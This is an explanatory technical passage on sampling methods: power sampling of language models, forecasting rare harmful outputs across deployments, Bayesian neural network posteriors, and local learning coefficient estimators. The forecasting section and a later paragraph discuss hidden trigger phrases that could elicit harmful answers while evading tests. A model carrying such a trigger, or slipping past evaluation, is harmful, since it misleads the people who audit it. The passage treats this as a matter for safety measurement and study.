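In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used the power distribution to get better answers from base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Developers usually improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Some researchers argue that this mostly raises the probability of reasoning the model could already produce. Karan and Du tried to get the same effect by sampling alone.

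Lowering the generation temperature is not enough, because it sharpens each next-token choice separately. To adapt their example, suppose a model writes only three two-token texts: *ab* with probability 0.4, and *ba* and *bb* with probability 0.3 each. At temperature ¼, the probability that the first token is *a* is 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or 16%. Under the power distribution with α = 4, it is 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 2 × 0.3⁴), or 61%. The results differ because *b* is the more common first token, but each text starting with *b* is less probable than *ab*.

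Their chain generates its proposals at temperature 1/α and then corrects for the difference. The temperature setting raises each next-token probability to the power α and divides by a normaliser z, the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. When this proposal probability goes into the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, the factors of p cancel and leave

r = (product of z along the new ending) / (product of z along the old ending).

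If the model gives one next token a probability of 1, z is 1. If it gives two tokens a probability of ½ each and α = 4, z is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or ⅛. In the example, a chain at ba always accepts a move to ab, because only one token can follow a, while two are equally likely after b. It accepts the reverse move with probability ⅛. These rejections raise the share of texts that begin with a from 16% to 61%.

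Running this chain on a complete answer would be slow, so Karan and Du build the answer in blocks. After generating each block, they take several chain steps, in which the cut can fall anywhere in the text so far, before adding the next. With 16 blocks of 192 tokens and 10 steps per block, a full-length answer of 3,072 tokens requires generating about 130,000 tokens. Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and did better on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

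Raising the probability to a power above 1 is the opposite of tempering. It makes the regions between modes less probable relative to the modes, so a Markov chain moves between different lines of reasoning less easily than it would under the model's own distribution.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the same target distribution by generating many drafts in parallel. If the drafts are generated at temperature 1/α, each new token multiplies its draft's weight by the normaliser z at that point. When the weights become too uneven, the algorithm copies the drafts with high weights, drops those with low weights and continues generating.

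*Power-SMC* (2026) reports that sequential Monte Carlo ran 7 to 40 times faster than the Markov chain and matched or beat its score in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Scalable Power Sampling* instead adjusts each next-token probability with an estimate of how good the continuations will be, and reports less than a tenth of the chain's delay. After many rounds of copying in sequential Monte Carlo, all the surviving drafts may share the same opening. Unlike a Markov chain, the algorithm can't go back and change it.

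### Cutting where the strategy changes

A Markov chain that repeatedly cuts a text at a random position and regenerates the rest seldom changes an early decision. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the example of a proof whose method the model chooses in the first few words. Proofs that use different methods form separate modes, and the chain rarely switches between them because nearly every cut falls after the method has been chosen.

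They choose cuts using the entropy of the next token, which is its average negative log-probability. Entropy is high where several continuations are plausible and low where the next token is nearly certain. Their chain cuts at a position with probability proportional to the fourth power of the rise in entropy there, so a position with twice the rise is 16 times as likely to be cut. These probabilities depend on the text, so the acceptance ratio corrects for them to keep the target the same. Strictly, the convergence guarantee also requires every position to have some chance of being cut. A tiny minimum probability would ensure this, but the algorithm as printed doesn't include one.

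Their theorem describes a simplified model in which all possible answers form a symmetrical tree. Each answer has T tokens and k real decisions, the first at position b₁, and every other token is forced. All answers have probabilities within a factor of e^η of equal, and entropy rises by the same amount at each decision and nowhere else. The chain with entropy-based cuts then comes within total variation distance ε of the target in at most

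e^(2η) · k · log(1/ε) steps,

while the chain with uniform cuts needs a number of steps proportional to at least T/b₁.

When T = 3,072, k = 5, b₁ = 10 and η = 0, entropy-based cuts bring the distance below ¼ in seven steps. With uniform cuts, the distance is still above ¼ after 88 steps, and it takes about 300 steps on average to get one cut that reaches back to the first decision.

The advantage depends on the answers having similar probabilities. If the model gives one answer twice the probability of another, the power distribution with α = 4 makes it 16 times as probable, and e^(2η) is then at least 16. The guarantee for the example rises from seven steps to at least 111, more than the 88 steps that uniform cuts are known to need. The theorem then no longer proves that entropy-based cuts are faster, though they may still be.

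Tests of the entropy rule itself are encouraging, although most cuts still missed the real decisions, whether chosen by entropy or uniformly. Zhou and colleagues had another language model label the cuts without knowing which method had chosen them. On MATH500, 19.6% of the entropy-based cuts fell at a real decision, compared with 5.6% of the uniform ones. On HumanEval, the figures were 29.0% and 9.3%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses entropy in a similar way and skips the chain steps in blocks where next-token entropy is low.

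For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, Zhou and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026 is a set of 30 olympiad-style problems:

| Test | Standard sampling | Low temperature | Sequential Monte Carlo | Chain, uniform cuts | Chain, entropy-based cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 79.0 |
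| HumanEval | 31.0 | 55.8 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.0 | 33.1 | 32.0 | 32.4 | 34.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Much of the gain over standard sampling comes from low temperature alone. Zhou and colleagues say their method consistently improves on uniform cuts, but their significance tests showed a clear improvement in only two of six combinations of model and test. In their implementation, sequential Monte Carlo took about as long as the chain, so the speed advantage that *Power-SMC* reports may depend on the software.

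They also compared the chain with generating several answers by standard sampling, using as many tokens as the chain, and keeping the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. On MATH500, this scored 75.7%, against 78.8% for the chain with the same model. On HumanEval, the same procedure at low temperature scored 61.0%, against 58.9% for the chain, but the difference was not significant.

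### What the scores say about the samples

A higher score doesn't show that a chain has reached its target. The chains with uniform and entropy-based cuts have the same target, so their average scores would match if both had converged. On MATH500, their scores with the mathematics model differ by about six percentage points, far more than chance would explain. At least one chain, probably the one with uniform cuts, was therefore still far from its target after 10 steps per block. Scores with entropy-based cuts also rose slightly when Zhou and colleagues allowed more steps.

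Power sampling brought little benefit in a separate test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it with uniform cuts to Qwen3-4B-Base on olympiad-style problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for always choosing the most probable next token. The share of answers ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. This could happen because repetitive text can have a high probability, as in the unreadable stories in Dorman and colleagues' study, and power sampling favours high-probability text whether or not it is sensible.

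Power sampling also changes the proportions of different answers by design. Suppose a model reaches one answer through 1,000 different texts, each with probability 0.02%, and another through a single text with probability 0.1%. The first answer is 200 times as common in the model's ordinary output. Under power sampling with α = 4, it is 1.6 times as common. Zhou and colleagues found that repeated power sampling solved about as many different problems as repeated standard sampling, so the method keeps some useful variety. But researchers who want to know how often a model gives each answer should sample it directly.

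### Letting the model accept or reject

A language model can also decide whether to accept a proposal. Researchers show it the current item x and a proposal y, such as two colours, and ask which is more typical of a ripe apple. If the model picks y with probability π(y)/[π(x) + π(y)], and proposals are equally likely in both directions, the flow from x to y is proportional to π(x)π(y)/[π(x) + π(y)]. Swapping x and y leaves this unchanged, so the chain's long-run distribution is π, even though nobody can write down a formula for π.

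Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) adapted this method from experiments on people in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. They found it more efficient than asking a model directly for examples. The resulting distribution describes the model's choices between pairs, which can differ from how often it would mention each item in ordinary text. The distribution also depends on the assumed choice rule. If the model chooses in proportion to π² rather than π, the chain samples π² and makes typical items look more dominant than they are.

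### From a few prompts to many

A chain over completions describes the model's behaviour on one prompt, but a widely used model receives billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random output shows the behaviour being studied. The model may refuse a prompt every time in a short test even if that prompt's elicitation probability is one in a million.

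Jones and colleagues then extrapolate the largest of these elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the study of maxima, suggest that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n for many distributions. The researchers fit this relation to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. If Q is this threshold, −log Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5 for ten times as many prompts. Dividing by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase gives 6.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, so the forecast probabilities are about 0.2% and 1.7%.

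The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for up to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model, rather than sampling many answers and judging each one.

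They report that 72% of their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit.

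Dorman and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Chains over completions would measure very small elicitation probabilities for a few prompts, and the tail fit would extrapolate from these to a whole deployment. This could help with behaviours that take many different forms, which no single answer can represent. However, errors in the chains' estimates would carry over into the forecast, and the fit depends on only ten values.

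The forecasts also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the tail continues smoothly beyond the test. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that reliably triggers a harmful answer, while similar prompts without the phrase get harmless answers. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including the phrase, and if it doesn't, the ten highest values would not reveal the trigger. In a deployment of 90,000 prompts, the chance that the phrase appears at least once is 83%.

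## Can sampling explore all the networks that fit the same data?

The chains in the previous section sample the outputs of one model with fixed weights. A chain that samples the weights instead can show which behaviours the training data leave open, if it covers the whole posterior. The fraction of sampled networks with a given behaviour then estimates the share of well-fitting networks that have it, weighted by the prior and by how well they fit. If that share is near 0% or 100%, the data and the prior largely determine whether a network has the behaviour, while a share of 40% leaves it uncertain.

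The same averaging gives predictions. With M sampled settings of the weights,

p(y | x, data) ≈ [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_M)] / M.

If half the sampled networks give "wolf" a probability near 100% for a photo and the other half give "husky" a probability near 100%, the average is about 50% for each animal, although no single network's prediction is close to 50%.

The posterior describes many networks, and a deployed model is only one of them. If 40% of those networks have some flaw, only testing the deployed model can show whether it has the flaw too. A trained network may not be typical of the posterior either. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary training with posterior sampling on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Both did about equally well on clean digits, but with heavy noise added to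 the images, the trained network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single posterior sample only about 20%. Training minimizes the loss, while most of the posterior's volume lies where the loss is somewhat higher.

### Billions of copies

Many of the posterior's modes are copies of one another, because hidden units can swap places without changing the network's output. In a network with one hidden layer of ten tanh units, the units can be ordered in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns. Combining the orders and sign patterns gives about 3.7 billion equivalent arrangements. If the prior is the same for every unit and symmetric around zero, all of these arrangements have the same posterior density.

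A chain can miss the other equivalent arrangements of the weights without missing any behaviour, so a large R-hat for individual weights does not necessarily mean that the chains' predictions differ.

Some modes do differ in behaviour, even in tiny networks. In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) studied a network with nine parameters and two hidden units that had to learn from 220 noisy points whether two inputs have the same sign. They used nested sampling, which starts with many draws from the prior and repeatedly replaces the worst-fitting draw with a better one. The method estimates the total probability in each mode by tracking how the remaining volume shrinks.

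Yallup and colleagues found 14 modes with at least a thousandth of the largest mode's probability. When they restricted the prior to exclude copies, which are the same network with its hidden units reordered or their signs flipped, two modes remained and the combined predictions looked the same. A layer of two units has 2² × 2! = 8 such equivalent arrangements, so two distinct modes could appear up to 16 times, close to the 14 found. One of the two fitted the training data better, but the other predicted new data better. Nested sampling can weight such modes properly, but Yallup and colleagues put its usual limit at around 1,000 parameters.

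### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues ran the largest known test of whether chains can explore the full posterior of a practical network. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which produces each new sample as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum for every weight.
2. Alternate many small updates, in which the gradient of the log posterior changes the momentum and the momentum moves the weights.
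3. Accept or reject the end point with a Metropolis-Hastings step.

Every update used the gradient over all the training data, which avoided the batch noise that affects SGLD. One network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, modified slightly to make its posterior well defined and smooth. It was trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The other network, CNN-LSTM, classified film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative.

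Sampling took so much computation because each trajectory was long. If the target were a round Gaussian with standard deviation α, each weight would swing back and forth with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on the random momentum and would therefore be an independent draw. Izmailov and colleagues therefore used trajectories of length πα/2, with α taken from the prior. For ResNet-20, α² = 1/5 gives a length of about 0.702, so with a step size of 0.00001 each sample took 70,248 updates. Three chains, each with 50 burn-in samples and 240 kept ones, needed about 61 million passes through the training data. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips, so each chain ran for about 12 days.

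They computed R-hat separately for the weights and for the network's predicted class probabilities on test inputs. In weight space, most values were small but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different distributions. In function space (the space of predictions), 91% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities and 98% of the IMDB ones had an R-hat below 1.1. Their formula differs slightly from the one given earlier. Under the earlier formula, the 1.1 threshold would be about 1.04, which is still looser than the recommended 1.01.

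Individual chains also moved between different functions. For some images, a single chain alternated between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and near 0. With the total computation held fixed, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

### Paths between modes

Earlier researchers found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks, a property called mode connectivity. A straight line between two such networks usually crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path can go around it. Izmailov and colleagues argue that the posterior contains large connected regions whose networks make varied predictions, and that HMC can travel along at least some of the connecting paths. They think it extremely unlikely that their chains jumped between isolated modes.

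Their plots of the posterior support this. They took three samples from one chain, 50 iterations apart, and plotted the density on the plane through all three. The samples appear on three isolated peaks, although the chain had moved from one to the next. A plane can cut a single winding ridge in several places, so peaks that look separate in a two-dimensional slice may be connected in the full space.

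A chain may not use a path that connects two regions. Suppose two wide regions are joined by a passage where the density is just as high, but which is 1% narrower in each of 1,000 directions. The passage's cross-section is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/23,000, of that of the regions, so the chain would rarely find the entrance even though the density never drops along the way.

Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested how connected the modes are in small networks with up to seven layers and 64 units per layer. They ran up to 12 chains, mostly with a version of HMC that sets its own trajectory lengths. In a seven-layer network, the chains stayed in separate modes in the first layer, moved much more freely in the deeper layers, and moved less freely again in the last. The researchers think this is because units in the middle layers can exchange roles more easily, whereas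 the first and last layers are tied to the inputs and outputs.

This suggests that a few chains might cover the distinct modes in the first layer, even though small networks can have more than 10²⁰⁰ equivalent arrangements. Predictions improved as Sommer and colleagues added chains, and 12 were enough for good results. But these results measure average predictions, so the chains could still have missed modes with different behaviour, just as extra starting points can all miss a small basin.

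The chains also failed often. With ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, many got stuck almost immediately and predicted worse than linear regression. Tanh units worked better, but became less reliable as the networks grew. In the main performance comparison, Sommer and colleagues discarded every chain that did worse than linear regression and pooled the rest. This is sensible for prediction, but the pooled samples no longer show how much posterior probability each region holds.

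Even the chains that worked well differed noticeably in their predictions. Sommer and colleagues conclude that a good diagnostic shouldn't penalise such differences, because chains in different modes should differ. They propose checking each chain separately by comparing its successive quarters and following its predictive score over time. These checks can show whether a chain has stabilised in its own region, but not whether the chains together give each region the right weight. R-hat is at least intended to test this weighting by comparing chains.

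### When the chains disagree

Yao and colleagues found that chains sampling the same network could agree or disagree depending on where they started. The network had 40 tanh units and over 31,000 weights, and it learned from 1,000 images of the digits 1 and 2. They forced the output weights into a fixed order to remove copies of the network that differ only in the order of their units. Copies with reversed signs remained, but those can't explain differences in predictions.

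One experiment ran 50 chains of 4,000 iterations from each of three sets of starting points. When the starting weights were widely spread, with magnitudes up to 50, the chains' predictions differed considerably and some were very poor. When every weight started within 0.001 of zero, all 50 chains were essentially identical.

The identical chains may have found nearly all the posterior probability, or they may simply have started in the same basin. The prior makes weights as large as 50 very unlikely, so many of the disagreeing chains were probably stuck in regions that hold almost none of the posterior probability. The experiment shows that agreement between chains depends on their starting points, but it doesn't show that the posterior has many important modes.

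To combine chains that disagree, Yao and colleagues use the weighting by held-out prediction mentioned earlier, known as stacking. Let pₖ(yᵢ) be the probability that chain k gives to training example i when that example is left out. Stacking chooses non-negative weights v₁, …, v_K that add up to 1 and maximise

Σᵢ log [v₁ p₁(yᵢ) + … + v_K p_K(yᵢ)].

Rerunning each chain with each example left out in turn would take far too long, so the paper instead weights each existing draw by one over the probability that draw gives to the omitted example. In the network experiment, the paper's own diagnostic flagged this approximation as unreliable. Stacking still predicted better than the other ways of weighting the widely spread chains, because it gave the poor ones little weight.

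Stacking weights can differ greatly from posterior probabilities. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, half of 100 data points come from a curve centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10, but the model allows only one centre. The posterior has two modes and puts almost all its probability on the one near 10. Stacking gives that mode a weight of 0.52, and the resulting mixture describes the data much better. A researcher who used stacking weights to estimate the posterior share of networks with some behaviour could therefore get a badly wrong answer.

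SGLD takes far less compute than HMC, but it may barely move from where it starts. Goan, Perrin and colleagues (2023), in *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran several samplers on image classifiers, including a version of ResNet-20. In theory, SGLD reaches the right distribution only if its steps shrink towards zero, but shrinking steps also keep it from moving far. In the tests, it settled into a steady state, with predictions close to those of a single network. With constant steps on CIFAR-10, 200 retained draws were equivalent to only about three independent draws along the direction in which they varied most.

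Another sampler in the same comparison, Boomerang, reached the full 200. However, it follows curved paths around the trained network where all the samplers started, so its draws can be nearly independent without ever leaving that network's surroundings. The comparison shows that SGLD explored poorly even near its starting point, but it doesn't test whether any of the samplers can move between modes.

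### Agreement on ordinary inputs

Differences in weights don't matter for prediction when the chains have found copies of the same network, because the copies compute the same function. In practice, researchers judge whether chains agree in function space by comparing their predictions on a fixed set of inputs, usually an ordinary test set. Two networks can match on every image in that set and still behave differently on other inputs.

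Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC chains agreed less on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. They compared the most likely class according to one chain with the most likely class according to the other two combined. These matched on 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 86% of images corrupted in ways such as blurring or added noise. The average total variation distance between the predicted probabilities rose from 0.074 to 0.133. Corrupted images are harder to classify, so more of them lie near the border between two classes, where small random differences between chains can change the answer. The lower agreement therefore doesn't prove that the chains are in different modes, but the figure for ordinary images can't be assumed to hold for unusual ones.

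In a simpler test, Izmailov and colleagues fitted a curve to points in three separate intervals. Two chains gave almost identical predictions, even in the gaps between the intervals. But both chains started with weights very close to zero, as did the 50 identical chains in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

Rare inputs are harder still. Suppose some of the networks that fit the data respond to a trigger phrase too rare to appear in the test set. R-hat could then be 1.00 for every test prediction even though the chains disagree completely about the phrase. A researcher who suspects the phrase can compare the chains on it. But agreement on the test set is very weak evidence that the chains also agree on triggers nobody has thought of.

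### Long chains and separately trained networks

The common alternative to a long chain is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starts, with their predictions averaged. Izmailov and colleagues compared both with SGLD on CIFAR-10. In the table, agreement is the percentage of images on which a method's most likely class matches that of HMC, and computation is measured in passes through the training data:

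| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 20 million | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| SGLD | 10,000 per chain | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| One trained network | 500 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

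On ordinary images, HMC beats the ensemble by about one percentage point but uses roughly 800 times as much computation. With equal computation, the ensemble would have about 40,000 networks, and nobody has run that comparison. SGLD and the ensemble used more similar amounts of computation and matched HMC's answers equally often on ordinary images. A cyclical version of SGLD with momentum matched them slightly more often, 92.7% of the time.

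HMC does much worse than the ensemble on corrupted images. This surprised Izmailov and colleagues, because many researchers recommend Bayesian methods when test data differ from training data. The networks HMC samples predict poorly here, but they may still accurately represent the range of networks that fit the training data. Many networks that fit clean images handle corrupted ones badly, and ordinary training may tend to avoid those networks.

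Training more networks would not turn an ensemble into a sample from the posterior, because the share of networks in each mode would approach the probability that training ends there, not the mode's posterior probability. For some purposes, the distribution of training outcomes is more useful. Separate training runs are independent draws from the networks that a given recipe produces, so the simple bound from direct sampling applies. If a researcher tests 50 networks for a behaviour and none shows it, then with 95% confidence the recipe produces it in less than about 6% of runs.

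With limited compute, training another network often helps more than exploring around an existing one. Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, trained ensembles of up to 16 networks on CIFAR-10, using three network designs. Adding a separately trained network always improved the predicted probabilities. Averaging ten versions saved near the end of each training run gave almost the same result as keeping only the last. Running MCMC on only the output layer also usually added little. Holodnak and Wollaber attribute these small gains to their simple methods of exploration, and don't conclude that exploring around a network is useless.

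Longer sampling around each network can improve predictions. Sommer and colleagues started a chain from every member of an ensemble, which also stopped the ReLU chains from getting stuck. With 1,000 samples, the combined chains gave higher probability to held-out data than the ensemble did on all six regression datasets. This comparison isn't equal either, because the sampling required computation beyond that used to train the ensemble. The starting points come from training, so each mode's share of the samples still reflects how often training finds it.

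Recent samplers have kept this design. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading samplers still have trouble moving through these posteriors and take considerably longer than ordinary training, even for small networks. It combines optimisation with several chains of a faster sampler. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts that sampler to small batches of data, and also describes running chains from several optimised starting points as the effective way to deal with multiple modes. These methods make sampling around trained networks more practical, but they still require finding the modes first.

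The two networks in Izmailov and colleagues' study appear to be the largest on which anyone has tested global exploration with chains that use all the data at every step. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and the film-review network has a few million, mostly in its table of word vectors. Researchers have run SGLD-like samplers on larger image classifiers, and Goan and colleagues mention one that matched the accuracy of ordinary training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos. But good accuracy doesn't show that a chain has explored the posterior, and for networks of that size there is no long HMC run to compare it with. Extending the HMC test to a large language model looks infeasible, because a single ResNet-20 sample took 70,000 passes through the data and developers usually train a large language model with only a few.

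## How accurate is sampling around one trained network?

Most samplers for large networks now explore only the region around one trained network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for a small language model in *Structural Inference*, both because they consider sampling the whole posterior computationally infeasible and because they want to study one particular set of trained weights. This local problem is easier, and mathematicians know the exact answer for some networks, so researchers can measure a sampler's error directly on those networks.

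The sampler targets the localised posterior from the first section, with inverse temperature β and a penalty of strength γ on squared distance from the trained weights w₀. The chain starts at w₀, so it doesn't have to find a mode first.

### Volume and curvature

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe a neighbourhood by how much of it has nearly optimal loss. Let V(δ) be the volume of weight settings near w₀ whose loss is less than δ above the loss at w₀. As δ shrinks,

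V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ,

sometimes with extra powers of log δ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A small LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost as well as w₀. Each time the tolerance δ halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify the set of good weights.

For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below δ when |w| < √δ. This interval has length 2δ^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2δ^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the intervals are 0.002 and 0.063 wide.

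Researchers usually describe a minimum by its curvature, using the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss. If H has a non-zero determinant and there are d weights, V(δ) is proportional to δ^(d/2)/√det H. The LLC is then d/2, and curvature affects only the constant c.

This formula breaks down at a degenerate minimum, where det H = 0. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at their minimum, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6. Counting the directions with non-zero curvature doesn't determine the LLC either. The two-weight losses w₁² and w₁² + w₂⁴ have the same H at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 3/4.

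Neural networks have many degenerate minima. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat along a curve in weight space. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, including this rescaling. Measures based on curvature can change under the same transformations.

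### Estimating the LLC from the average loss

The estimator needs only Lₙ, the average loss over the n training examples, at the sampled weights and at w₀:

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀)).

The loss w⁴ is a simple example of why it works. If we write t for nβ and ignore the penalty, the normalising constant is Z(t) = ∫ exp(−t w⁴) dw. Substituting w = t^(−1/4) u gives Z(t) = t^(−1/4) times a constant. The average loss is −d log Z/dt = 1/(4t), and multiplying by t gives the LLC, 1/4. The same steps for w² give 1/2.

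Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following the statistician Sumio Watanabe, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Hitchcock and Hoogland quote Watanabe's theorem that, with this β, the estimator of λ is unbiased in the limit of large n. If the network can represent the true distribution exactly, the variance is at most about λ/(2 log n). For λ = 1,000 and a million examples, that is a standard deviation of about 6, or 0.6% of λ.

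The theorem assumes exact draws from a bounded region around w₀, but a Gaussian penalty has no boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the penalty gives the same λ under suitable conditions on γ, but they haven't proved it or worked out the conditions.

### Steps that are too long or too short

In the earlier example of runaway Langevin steps, with log π(w) = −w⁴, a step lands farther from the peak than it started if |w| is above 1/√ε, ignoring the noise. This threshold is 3.2 for ε = 0.1 and 32 for ε = 0.001. Smaller steps raise the threshold, but the noise will eventually carry the chain past any threshold, and the chain can then run away. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a general result that plain Langevin steps diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

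Deep linear networks fall into this class. With M layers, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a polynomial of degree M in the weights, so the squared error has degree 2M and its gradient has degree 2M − 1. The usual convergence theorems apply with one layer, where the gradient is linear, but not with two, where it is cubic. The localising penalty doesn't help, because it only adds a linear term to the gradient and doesn't remove the higher-degree terms.

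Even a stable chain can give wrong estimates. Suppose the loss in some direction is hw². Each step moves the weight a fraction a = εnβh of the way back to the minimum and then adds noise. Ignoring the penalty and the noise from small batches, the long-run estimate for this direction is

½ / (1 − a/2),

when it should be ½. With a = 0.2 the estimate is 11% too high, with a = 1 it is twice the correct value, and at a = 2 or more the chain diverges.

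Short steps instead make the estimate too low, because the chain starts at the minimum and takes time to climb to its typical loss. After T steps, the estimate has reached only 1 − (1 − a)^(2T) of its long-run value, which is 18% if aT = 0.1.

Plain SGLD has to use the same step size in every direction. If a = 0.2 in the most sharply curved direction, 45,000 steps are enough for directions with up to about 4,500 times less curvature. In flatter directions, the estimate is still well below its final value after that many steps.

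### Tests against known answers

Calculating an LLC exactly requires a construction from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. Deep linear networks are an exception, thanks to a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their loss has complicated degenerate minima.

Lau and colleagues tested SGLD on randomly generated deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The estimates followed the formula closely across this range, including when they started from weights found by ordinary training. However, the formula gives the smallest LLC of any optimal weight setting, and the tested networks could have been at settings with larger LLCs. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the test therefore compared the estimates with a lower bound on the right answer.

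Their own benchmark uses weights whose LLC is known exactly. "Special" weights are the most degenerate optimal settings, where Aoyagi's formula is exact, and they tested these in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. "Generic" weights are usually less degenerate, and finding their LLC means solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited those networks to about 10,000 parameters. Each run started at the optimal weights, took 50,000 steps and kept the last 10%, using a million data points, batches of 500 and γ = 1.

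They compared five samplers. One adjusts SGLD using RMSProp, a method borrowed from ordinary training that gives each weight its own step size,

εᵢ = ε / (√vᵢ + c),

where vᵢ is a running average of that weight's squared gradients and c is a small constant. Weights with steep gradients take shorter steps. A version based on Adam, another training method, also averages the gradients over time. SGHMC instead adds momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs.

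| Sampler | Small networks, special and generic weights | Networks of 1 to 100 million weights, special only |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low at special weights, accurate at generic ones | Average error near zero only at step sizes where many runs diverge |
| RMSProp-SGLD | Too high at generic weights, with low variance | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes; fails visibly when steps are too long |
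| Adam-SGLD | Too high at generic weights, with low variance | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes; gets worse gradually, with less warning |
| SGHMC | Accurate at both, more precise at generic weights | Accurate at some step sizes, with a worse balance of error and variance |
| SGNHT | Accurate at both, more precise at generic weights | Accurate at some step sizes, with a worse balance of error and variance |

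Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD. It ranked networks by LLC more reliably than samplers that don't give each weight its own step size. When the step size was too large, its estimates rose far above d/2, the largest value the LLC can take, which made the error easy to detect. Its lead was less clear for networks of 100,000 weights and narrowed at 100 million.

The recommendation is based on tests at special weights, since nobody has tested large networks at generic ones. On the small networks, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the RMSProp and Adam versions overestimate at generic weights. One possible cause is that their step sizes depend on past gradients, which slightly changes the chain's long-run distribution unless the algorithm corrects for it, and the printed algorithms do not.

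Slow exploration may explain why SGLD underestimates the LLC at special weights. For example, a two-layer network with one unit per layer, weights a and b, and a correct output of zero has loss a²b², and its most degenerate minimum is at a = b = 0. With a million data points and γ = 1, exact sampling would give an estimate of about 0.43, close to the true LLC of 0.5. An SGLD chain with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the step size Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks, gives only about 0.07 after 50,000 steps. The loss is so flat near the origin that the chain hasn't yet moved far enough to raise it much. Wider layers would make the loss rise faster, because many products like ab add together, but extra layers would make it rise more slowly. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried longer steps at special weights, which barely improved SGLD's estimates and made more runs fail.

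### From linear networks to transformers

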